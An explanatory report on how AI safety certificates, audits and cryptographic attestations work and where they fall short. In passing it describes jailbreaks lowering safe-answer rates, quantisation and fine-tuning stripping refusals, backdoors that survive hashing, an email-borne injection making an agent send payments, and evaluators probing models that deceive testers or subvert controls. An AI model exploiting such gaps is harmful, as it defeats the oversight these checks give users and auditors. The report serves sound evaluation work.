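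Competition between certifiers could also help, since Lizzeri finds that it can lead them to reveal everything. Evidence from practice is less encouraging. In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, Shapiro and Vu (2025) cite research in which bond ratings became less accurate as competition between agencies increased. They also ran laboratory experiments in which two sellers competed on price. The sellers earned more when certification was noisy than when it was accurate, especially if their products were of similar quality, because accurate certificates showed buyers the similarity and drove prices down. Sellers in such a market would have little reason to demand a better certifier.

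TRUSTe fits the theory quite well. Certified sites paid it up to $7,999 a year. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The US Federal Trade Commission (2015) later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled. Fees may not fully explain TRUSTe's leniency, because BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 and was stricter. Edelman suggests that BBB's long tradition of self-regulation protected it from the temptation to issue unearned certificates.

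### What people take a mark to mean

All of these models assume that buyers understand the mark. If they had understood TRUSTe's seal, it should have become worthless and disappeared. Edelman suggests that some users were slow to notice that the membership had changed, and that others simply trusted any seal. The membership seems to have got worse. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had no ratings from those years, so had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did later.

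Edelman thinks users also took TRUSTe's seal as a sign of good business practice in general, although its rules didn't restrict the software a site could offer. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certifications.

Customers may similarly treat a restaurant's hygiene grade as a sign of more than hygiene. Kang found in *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* that New York restaurants with an A for hygiene also had higher ratings for food, decor and service. Those ratings were more strongly associated with the grade than with the underlying inspection score. This is only a correlation, and a well-run restaurant is probably good at several things.

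People can also misread a missing mark. In the Los Angeles cities where displaying the card was voluntary, a restaurant with a B could choose not to display it. Jin and Leslie found no significant difference in revenue between grades in those cities. They suspect customers thought display was compulsory and assumed a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument for coarse grades depends on buyers being suspicious of uncertified sellers, which these customers apparently were not.

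How a result is presented also affects behaviour. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. The paper reports that purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to the others. The researchers then added an alert to the pages of only the low-scoring restaurants, and intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one. The alert added no information beyond the score. It worked because it made a bad result hard to miss, whereas most certification marks advertise a good one.

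These studies concern websites and restaurants, and buyers of AI systems may read a safety mark differently. A procurement team has more time than a diner, but it could make the same mistakes, such as taking a pass on a test of how the model handles harmful requests as a sign that the model is also accurate or secure. An organisation that plans to issue an AI mark could test this before launch by showing some buyers the mark and others the rates for each category, then asking each group which uses they would approve.

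### Which conditions hold for AI evaluations

The case for coarse grades such as pass or fail is that they encourage developers to participate, so it is weak for AI tests that don't need the developer's help. Anyone with an account can send harmful requests to a public model and count the unsafe answers, and anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note that product reviewers, who also don't need permission, usually publish detailed scores.

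Evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, switch off its safeguards or read internal records. A developer might refuse if the evaluator insisted on publishing every rate, and the public could then be better off with a pass than with no result. But this argument holds only if the cost of taking part is high. In the first example, it had to exceed about $31 when the average product was worth $50. For a large developer, the cost of staff time for an outside test is probably tiny compared with what the model earns, although exposing trade secrets could do serious harm. A small developer may struggle to afford even the staff time.

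The models by Lizzeri and by Harbaugh and Rasmusen also assume that sellers know their own quality. AI developers often run or commission a test because they don't know how the model will do, and they can decide whether to publish the result after seeing it. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) studies a seller who has to pay more for finer evidence. The seller collects only enough evidence to separate good news from bad, pays to certify the good news and doesn't disclose the bad.

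Chance makes this worse. A model with a true unsafe-answer rate of 6% has about a 15% chance of passing the fictional test once. If the developer commissions five such independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Buyers who saw only the successful certificate could not know about the other four tests. An evaluator could prevent this by announcing each test before running it, so that buyers could see when a result was missing.

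Developers can also change their models, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen's sellers can't do with their products, so the restaurant evidence is relevant. A developer can aim at a threshold more precisely than a restaurant owner, who doesn't know when the inspector will come or what they will notice. A developer with a copy of the test can run it every day during training and stop as soon as the score is good enough. If the evaluator keeps the requests secret and replaces them regularly, the developer has to improve on the whole category to be confident of passing.

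AI evaluators differ more in how they are funded. Government institutes don't depend on fees from developers, and METR took no payment from Anthropic for its work on Mythos 5.2. An unpaid evaluator can still depend on a developer for early access to the next model, and it could lose that access after a damaging report. TRUSTe had about 1,500 members and could have expelled several without losing much income, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator that loses access to one of them can no longer study a large part of its field.

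## What AI certificates and outside audits vouch for

An evaluator's income and access can affect what it reports, but readers of an AI certificate also need to know what the evaluator examined. Some certificates cover a company's procedures, and others cover a product or a set of answers. Buyers can easily confuse them because any of them may appear as a badge on a product page.

### ISO/IEC 42001

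ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people and check whether its procedures work. It must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls the standard lists. An outside certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

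The standard doesn't set a maximum rate of unsafe answers. For the fictional model, the auditor would check whether the developer had a testing procedure, followed it and dealt with bad results. The developer could get the certificate whether its model gave unsafe answers to 2% or 30% of harmful requests. The US government's software form also described how a supplier worked, but with the certificate, an outsider has checked the claims.

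The public usually sees the organisation's name, the certification body, the dates and a sentence on which activities the certificate covers. The audit report normally stays private. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that the assessment firm Schellman had certified it. A buyer couldn't tell from that certificate alone how often any Claude model would help with harmful requests. "ISO-certified" describes the organisation rather than the model, though good procedures probably make such failures easier to find and fix.

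### CE marking under the EU AI Act

CE marking, by contrast, applies to products. The EU AI Act will require it for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The EU has postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply to stand-alone systems such as recruitment software from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as toys from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2027.

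For most stand-alone systems, the maker checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and applies the mark. An outside assessor, called a notified body, takes part in assessing some biometric systems and products whose existing rules require one. When it does, its identification number appears next to the mark. A mark without a number therefore suggests that the maker did the checking, and isn't evidence that a European authority approved the product.

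The Act requires makers to test high-risk systems against thresholds set in advance, but each maker chooses its own thresholds to suit the system's purpose. The mark looks the same whether a maker allowed one error in 100 or one in 1,000. A buyer would learn much more from the instructions supplied with the system, which have to state its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm.

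CE marking covers many laws besides the AI Act, including those on electrical safety, and a CE mark on an AI product sold in 2026 almost certainly concerns one of those. Even after the new duties begin, a general-purpose model such as Claude won't on its own carry a mark under the AI Act, because that mark is for high-risk systems. A company that builds a recruitment tool on Claude would have to assess and mark the tool.

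### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closer to certifying behaviour. AIUC is a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. An auditor reviews the company's safeguards in areas such as security, reliability and data protection, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint offering from AIUC and AICPA, the American accountants' institute. It pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a service company's controls, and includes new technical tests every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance services, and so has a commercial interest in praising the offering.

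A buyer who sees the certificate may assume it applies to the agent as they will use it. But an agent that passed with permission to read a customer database could behave differently once the buyer also lets it issue refunds.

The link to insurance could make the certificate more informative, because an insurer that pays claims loses money if the tests are too easy. Suppose an insured agent receives 1,000 harmful requests a year and each unsafe answer costs the insurer $500. The insurer should expect claims of $10,000 a year if the agent answers 2% of those requests unsafely, and $40,000 if it answers 8% unsafely. The insurer needs that rate to set a price, even if the public sees only a certificate. The incentive to test strictly is much weaker if the company that arranges the insurance leaves most of the losses to another company, because it would still earn more by certifying more customers.

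### How AILuminate computes a grade

AILuminate grades the actual answers that chat systems give. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, launched it in December 2024 to cover 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad specialist advice. MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts and kept half of them secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. A group of AI models marks each answer as violating or acceptable.

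MLCommons then divides the tested system's share of violating answers by the share for a reference built from two small open-weight models. This ratio determines the grade, except for the top grade, which has a fixed limit. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that the reference gives violating answers to 3% of prompts.

| Grade | Rule | Range with a 3% reference |
|---|---|---|
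| Excellent | Below 0.1% violating answers | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference rate | 0.1% to 1.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1.5% to 4.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 4.5% to 9% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 9% |

If the fictional 500 requests were graded this way, the model's overall rate of 2% would get a Good. Its worst category, at 8%, would get a Fair if the reference also scored 3% there, and the run with safeguards off would get a Poor. The three companies in the original example would learn much more from the five grades than from a pass, if the evaluator published all three results.

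Each grade still covers a wide range of unsafe-answer rates. With a 3% reference, a Very Good model could give unsafe answers to 0.1% of prompts or to nearly 1.5%, a fifteenfold difference. The number of prompts also matters near a boundary. The fictional overall result, 2% of 500 prompts, had a 95% interval of 1.1% to 3.6%, so the model's true grade could be Very Good. With 12,000 independent prompts and the same 2% rate, the interval would be about 1.8% to 2.3%, well inside Good. A test of 500 prompts could never justify an Excellent, because even with no unsafe answers the interval reaches 0.76%.

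"Good" means that the model violates about as often as the reference, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the model meets an absolute standard of safety. If MLCommons adopted a better reference with a violation rate of 1%, the fictional model, at 2%, would drop to "Fair" without having changed. The grade is also based on answers in a chat, so it is weak evidence about what an agent with access to a company's network might do.

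### How deep the audit went

An AILuminate grade is based on a known set of prompts, but a certificate seldom shows how thoroughly the auditor searched for faults. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault. A shallow audit finds 30% of these faults and a deep audit finds 90%, and neither raises false alarms.

| | Shallow audit | Deep audit |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a clean result | 94% | 82% |
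| Share of those models that have the fault anyway | 15% | 2% |

A clean result from the deep audit is much more reassuring. If half of developers choose each kind of audit and the mark shows only that the result was clean, the buyer has to assume a 9% chance of a fault for every developer with the mark. The mark also gives developers a reason to avoid the deep audit, which would raise their chance of a bad result from 6% to 18% without earning them a better mark.

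*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting an audit's depth separately, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for developers of the most capable models.
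- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risk across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** would go deeper still, but isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

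The assurance level describes the audit, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. Readers could then tell whether a clean result came from a quick look or a long investigation.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because testing one component can lead to a wrong conclusion about the total risk. A model might refuse every harmful request while the company's weak security lets someone steal it and remove the refusals. Even a thorough and correct audit of the model alone could miss this, so a reader needs to know an audit's scope as well as its level.

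A company could still use the scale as a mark by advertising that it was "AAL-2 audited", and customers might take the 2 as a safety score. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and they recommend accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which would probably get more work if auditing grew. That is a reason to examine the paper's case for more audits carefully, but it doesn't weaken the case for reporting depth and findings separately.

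Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't replace audits, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They would let auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. Outside readers would then have to rely on the auditor's conclusion, and the assurance level would help them decide how much to trust it.

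### What US rules will produce

The first US laws mostly require developers to publish documents they write themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what they removed and why.

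New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 report in The Paypers. California allows 15 days for most incidents. A framework describes what a developer intends to do, and an incident report is evidence that something went wrong. A lack of incident reports could mean that the model is safe or that the developer failed to notice a problem.

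According to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 guide *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How useful these audits are to a buyer will depend heavily on what the auditors have to judge. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework can vouch only for compliance. Because frameworks are often vague about which risks are acceptable, the developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model. An auditor who tests the safeguards could report how often they failed.

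The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, calls for a finding of this second kind, at least on paper. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

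The companies have since agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
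| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these is a deadline for publishing a finding, and Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. In January, the public may therefore know that all six companies have hired an auditor without knowing what any auditor found. A company could also hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards in place. That may be sensible if the auditor needs time to prepare, but it means a company can truthfully say it has an external auditor before there is much to audit.

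Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Customers could then mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. None of the five commitments supplies the missing definitions. Desai's firm would probably benefit from stricter qualifications for auditors. Desai also warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers.

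### What outside evaluators may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to bring in outside evaluators, under agreements that can affect what the public learns. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get "employee-like access" and publish its risk assessments. The six-person team has company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower publication rights.

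In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

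Readers therefore know the finding and roughly how deep the assessment went, but can't check much of the reasoning. This matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion. Still, a reader who knows that evidence is missing is much better placed than one who sees a confident verdict and assumes all the evidence was published.

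Companies had similar control over evidence earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The autumn arrangement seems to have changed METR's access more than it changed Anthropic's power to withhold evidence.

OpenAI chose four assessors for its programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the company describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.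 These are the main publication terms:

| Evaluator | What it may publish | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator may disclose about the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its risk assessments | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on the missing material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
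| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on released models | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research also can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, but it confirms a fact and doesn't certify that anything meets a standard. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer told the team that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. Without records of its own, Apollo Research might be able to publish only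 that OpenAI had declined to confirm something relevant to monitoring.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its analysis of the models' internal workings to make improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. A reader who knew only that OpenAI had "four independent assessors" could wrongly assume that all four were meant to give the public a verdict.

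NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers were disappointed with the programme because they think it falls far short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, but not the stronger pledge that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on September 12. If he is right, a record stating only that OpenAI had met the accord's requirement for an outside evaluator would be correct but would leave out the shortfall in access that the researchers are complaining about.

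The terms do partly protect the evaluators' independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

The committee may learn something that the public can't, because Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about it. If that model deceived its testers and the released models didn't, the public report could describe only the good results. Transluce could add that OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions, which an attentive reader would take as a warning, but a buyer who saw only "independently assessed" wouldn't see that statement.

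## What a signature proves, and when a result expires

Even an honest report from an independent evaluator can be altered before it reaches a buyer, or attached to a model the evaluator never tested. Digital signatures solve both problems well. They don't improve the test itself, and a signed result can go out of date while its signature remains valid.

### How a signature ties a result to a file

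For the fictional model, the process would have three steps:

1. **Hash the weights.** The evaluator uses a hash function such as SHA-256 to compute the model file's digest, a 64-character fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. **Sign the statement.** The evaluator writes a statement with the digest, the date and the result (10 unsafe answers in 500), then signs it with a private key that nobody else has.
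3. **Verify both.** The recipient uses the evaluator's public key to check that nobody has changed the statement. It then hashes its own copy of the model and compares the digests.

A recipient who skips the last comparison may have a genuine statement about a different model. For very large models, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing each layer separately and combining the results into one digest. It is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard.

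If both checks succeed, the recipient knows who made the claim, which file it concerns and that the wording is intact. But an evaluator who used a broken grader or invented the 2% could produce an equally valid signature. A matching digest doesn't show that the file is harmless either. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a release check that allows, quarantines or blocks a model based on its signed evidence. They acknowledge that such checks can't rule out a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. If the developer added the backdoor before hashing the file, the digests would still match.

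Recipients can rely less on the developer's word if someone else's computer makes the record. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) present a prototype platform that trains a model, hashes the data, the model and the metrics, and signs the record itself. In their tests, it reliably detected unauthorised changes. Users are limited to a few approved types of training because running their own code could let them falsify the record. A neutral platform could run safety tests in the same way, but recipients would then have to trust its operator.

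### Proofs that a model got its score

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, which in AI are usually the model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated this end to end for evaluations of many kinds of model.

The developer converts the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic relations that the calculation has to satisfy. It runs the test as usual. For each output, it then generates a proof that a model with a given digest produced that output from a given input. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score. To keep the outputs private, the developer can add another proof that covers the scoring.

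Early on, generating one proof for a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219 GB key, although checking the proof took under three seconds. Each proof covered a single token, so at that speed, proving a 100-token answer to each of the 500 fictional requests would take more than four years on one machine.

Proofs have since become much faster and cheaper to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, an earlier proof system, at 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. If each fictional request and its answer came to 4,096 tokens, proving all 500 would take about 13 hours and cost about $32.

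Solberg's proofs don't fully hide the weights, so they suit open-weight models. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a way for users to confirm which model answered them. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, which is heavy for every chat message but probably acceptable for a 500-request test.

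The proofs leave several gaps:

- **The choice of test.** South and colleagues note that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A developer could also test twenty versions of a model and publish the proof for the best one.
- **The grading.** A proof can establish that the model gave 500 particular answers, but somebody has to judge that ten of them were unsafe. The developer could include an AI grader in the proof, which would show that the grader ran correctly and not that its judgements were right.
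- **The version.** Solberg's system proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this version's top choice of next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. On two related models, its scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic stayed within 1.7 points of the original's. Refusals may be more fragile, so the evaluator should run the safety test on the version that the proofs cover.

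*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to close the last gap by proving the computation the provider actually runs. To save work, the system checks a random sample of it. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words in every reply, and still be accepted. Song chose this limit to catch wholesale cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model. Lowering it to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. A user who saw only "proof verified" wouldn't know which limit applied.

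### Attestation by trusted hardware

Another method needs less computation but relies on a chip with a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. In Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues' *LAMINATOR* (2024), a program there loads the model and the test set, runs the test and calculates the score. The chip then signs the score together with digests of the model and the test set. The recipient also checks a digest of the program, so the developer can't substitute one that always reports 99%.

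The extra work is mostly hashing and signing, which takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. But the largest model in the experiments had about 15 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. Some newer chips can protect bigger models.

The recipient also has to trust the chip maker. Vandendriessche and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips through side channels like timing. An attacker who extracted the signing key could sign any score.

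| Method | What the recipient still has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The evaluator, for everything in the statement | Very little |
| Trusted hardware | The chip, its maker and the measuring program | Suitable chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the software that implements it | Often 40 to 95 times the computing time of the answers |

Laminator leaves certifying the test set's quality to a trusted organisation, because the chip can confirm only which test set the program used.

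### When the file changes

Companies often modify a model before using it. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) or quantise it (store its weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware). Either change gives the file a new digest, so a careful deployment check would reject the old result. The new digest doesn't show whether the model has become more dangerous.

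Researchers have known since at least 2023 that a little fine-tuning can remove a chat model's refusals, and that even harmless training data can weaken them. *VeriLoRA* (2025) took between two and just over four minutes to prove that the training computations for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters were done correctly. Such a proof doesn't show that the model is safe, because following a training plan exactly can still make a model less safe.

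Ordinary quality checks can miss a loss of safety when a model is quantised, or compressed. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantised copies of six small models. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a copy of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8 points higher on a measure of text quality, but its refusal rate fell by 68 points.

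| Compression method | Copies tested | Copies with steady quality but far fewer refusals | Largest change in refusals, according to an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 2 or 3 bits | 12 | 2 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

A label such as "4-bit" is too vague for a safety record, because three methods that use about four bits gave very different results. The tests used single requests. None of the models was much larger than 7 billion parameters, so larger models may react differently.

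*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports smaller changes in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. On 300 prompts, a 4-bit copy complied with 54% of deceptive requests, up from 43% for the original. Its compliance with other harmful requests rose from 15% to 19%, which could easily be chance. With AWQ, compliance with those other requests fell to 11%. In a smaller Qwen3 model, apparent compliance rose from 57% to 78% at 4 bits, but 42% of its answers were incoherent. The AI judge may have counted some incoherent answers as compliance because it didn't recognise them as refusals.

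Attackers can also exploit the difference between a model and its compressed copy. Kadadekar cites earlier work by Egashira and colleagues, in which quantisation activated harmful behaviour absent from the original. Agnihotri and colleagues left the model unaltered and searched for a string of text that would make only the 4-bit copy comply. With the string added, the copy's compliance rose from 44% to 46%, while the original's fell from 36% to 33%. The effect is small, but an evaluator who tried the string only on the original would have concluded that it was harmless.

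A quantised model often loses its outside protections too. *MOMAT* (2026) notes that models on phones and other devices typically run without the separate safety models and monitoring that a hosted service has. For a phone version of the fictional model, even the 30% result with safeguards off might be too low.

Sharif's proposal includes a signed record for each quantised copy that links it to the original and lists the rounding error in every layer. The record would help detect a corrupted copy, but it probably couldn't replace a safety test. Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, yet this difference didn't distinguish the dangerous copies from the rest.

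### When the file stays the same

Users of a hosted model have no file to hash, and the provider can change what runs behind the same name. Song lists changes that could save a provider money, including using a smaller model at busy times, heavier quantisation or a cheaper system prompt, but doesn't show how often providers make them. Changing the system prompt alone could matter a lot, since failure rates differed elevenfold between Anthropic's consumer site and its API.

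Sharif proposes that providers sign every reply along with the digest of the model that produced it. The signature would protect against tampering on the way to the user, but the provider fills in the digest, which makes the receipt what Song calls "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge a reply, which the provider then has to prove the tested model could have produced. Suppose a provider secretly uses a smaller model for 5% of replies. A customer who challenges 20 replies at random has a 64% chance of including at least one from the smaller model, and over 99% with 100 challenges. The check has to allow for small numerical differences. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that hosted models can give different answers to the same question even at a temperature of zero, a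 setting at which they should always choose the most likely word.

New attacks can overturn a result even if the model has not changed. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested eight models on harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

| Model | Safe answers without a jailbreak | Safe answers with one |
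|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, with extended reasoning | 97.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 35.4% |

Even the most resistant model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, would pass the fictional 5% rule on the plain requests and fail it under attack. These jailbreaks already existed, so an evaluator could have included them, but an evaluator can't include an attack that hasn't been invented yet. If somebody invents one next month, the signature on a pass issued today will still verify.

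Adding tools also leaves the model file unchanged, so the digest would still match. If a company lets the fictional model read incoming email and send payments, a stranger could email it instructions to transfer money, and the 500 test requests didn't include that kind of attack. Sharif's deployment record covers the weights and the hardware but has no field for tools or the system prompt. A more useful digest would cover the whole configuration, so that adding a payment tool would change the digest and show that the old result no longer applies.

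### Expiry dates, revocation and retesting

An expiry date is easy to add and easy for a program to check. CycloneDX's attestations already have an optional field for one. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months at most, and Sharif's was due to expire on October 2, 2026. Choosing the period is difficult because a jailbreak could make a result wrong the next day, while an unchanged model in a closed system might stay safe for years.

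Under Sharif's proposal, a provider whose signing key is stolen removes it from a public list and publishes a notice, and recipients must then reject anything signed with that key. But if the key is secure and the 2% figure turns out to be wrong, the evaluator has no standard way to withdraw that figure. Revoking the key would also cancel every sound result signed with it.

To illustrate the trade-offs, suppose that attacks serious enough to overturn a pass appear at random, about once a year. Suppose also that each retest finds the problem and the developer fixes it immediately.

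| Arrangement | Average days per year when a wrong pass is still in force |
|---|---|
| Expiry and retest every three years | 249 |
| Expiry and retest every year | 134 |
| Expiry and retest every three months | 42 |
| Retest every year, with revocation 30 days after an attack appears | 18 |

Fast revocation does best here, but the model would have no pass for an average of 116 days a year. A developer that depends on the pass would want an earlier retest. Revocation also needs an evaluator who keeps watching for attacks and is willing to act on them. TRUSTe's two revocations in ten years suggest that a certifier paid by its members may be unwilling to act.

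A deployment check could also miss a revocation notice because of a network fault, or because somebody had blocked it. A "deny if a revocation exists" rule would then approve the model, which in-toto's monotonic principle is meant to prevent. A safer rule would require a signed statement, no more than a week old, that the result still stands. If the evaluator withdrew the result or simply stopped checking, approval would lapse within a week.

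Of these remedies, only retesting produces new evidence about the model. It makes most sense after a change to the weights, system prompt, safeguards or tools, or when a serious new attack appears. If a new attack prompts the retest, the evaluator has to add it to the test, because repeating the old 500 requests would mostly reproduce the old result. A small rise in unsafe answers, such as from 10 to 14, could easily be due to chance.

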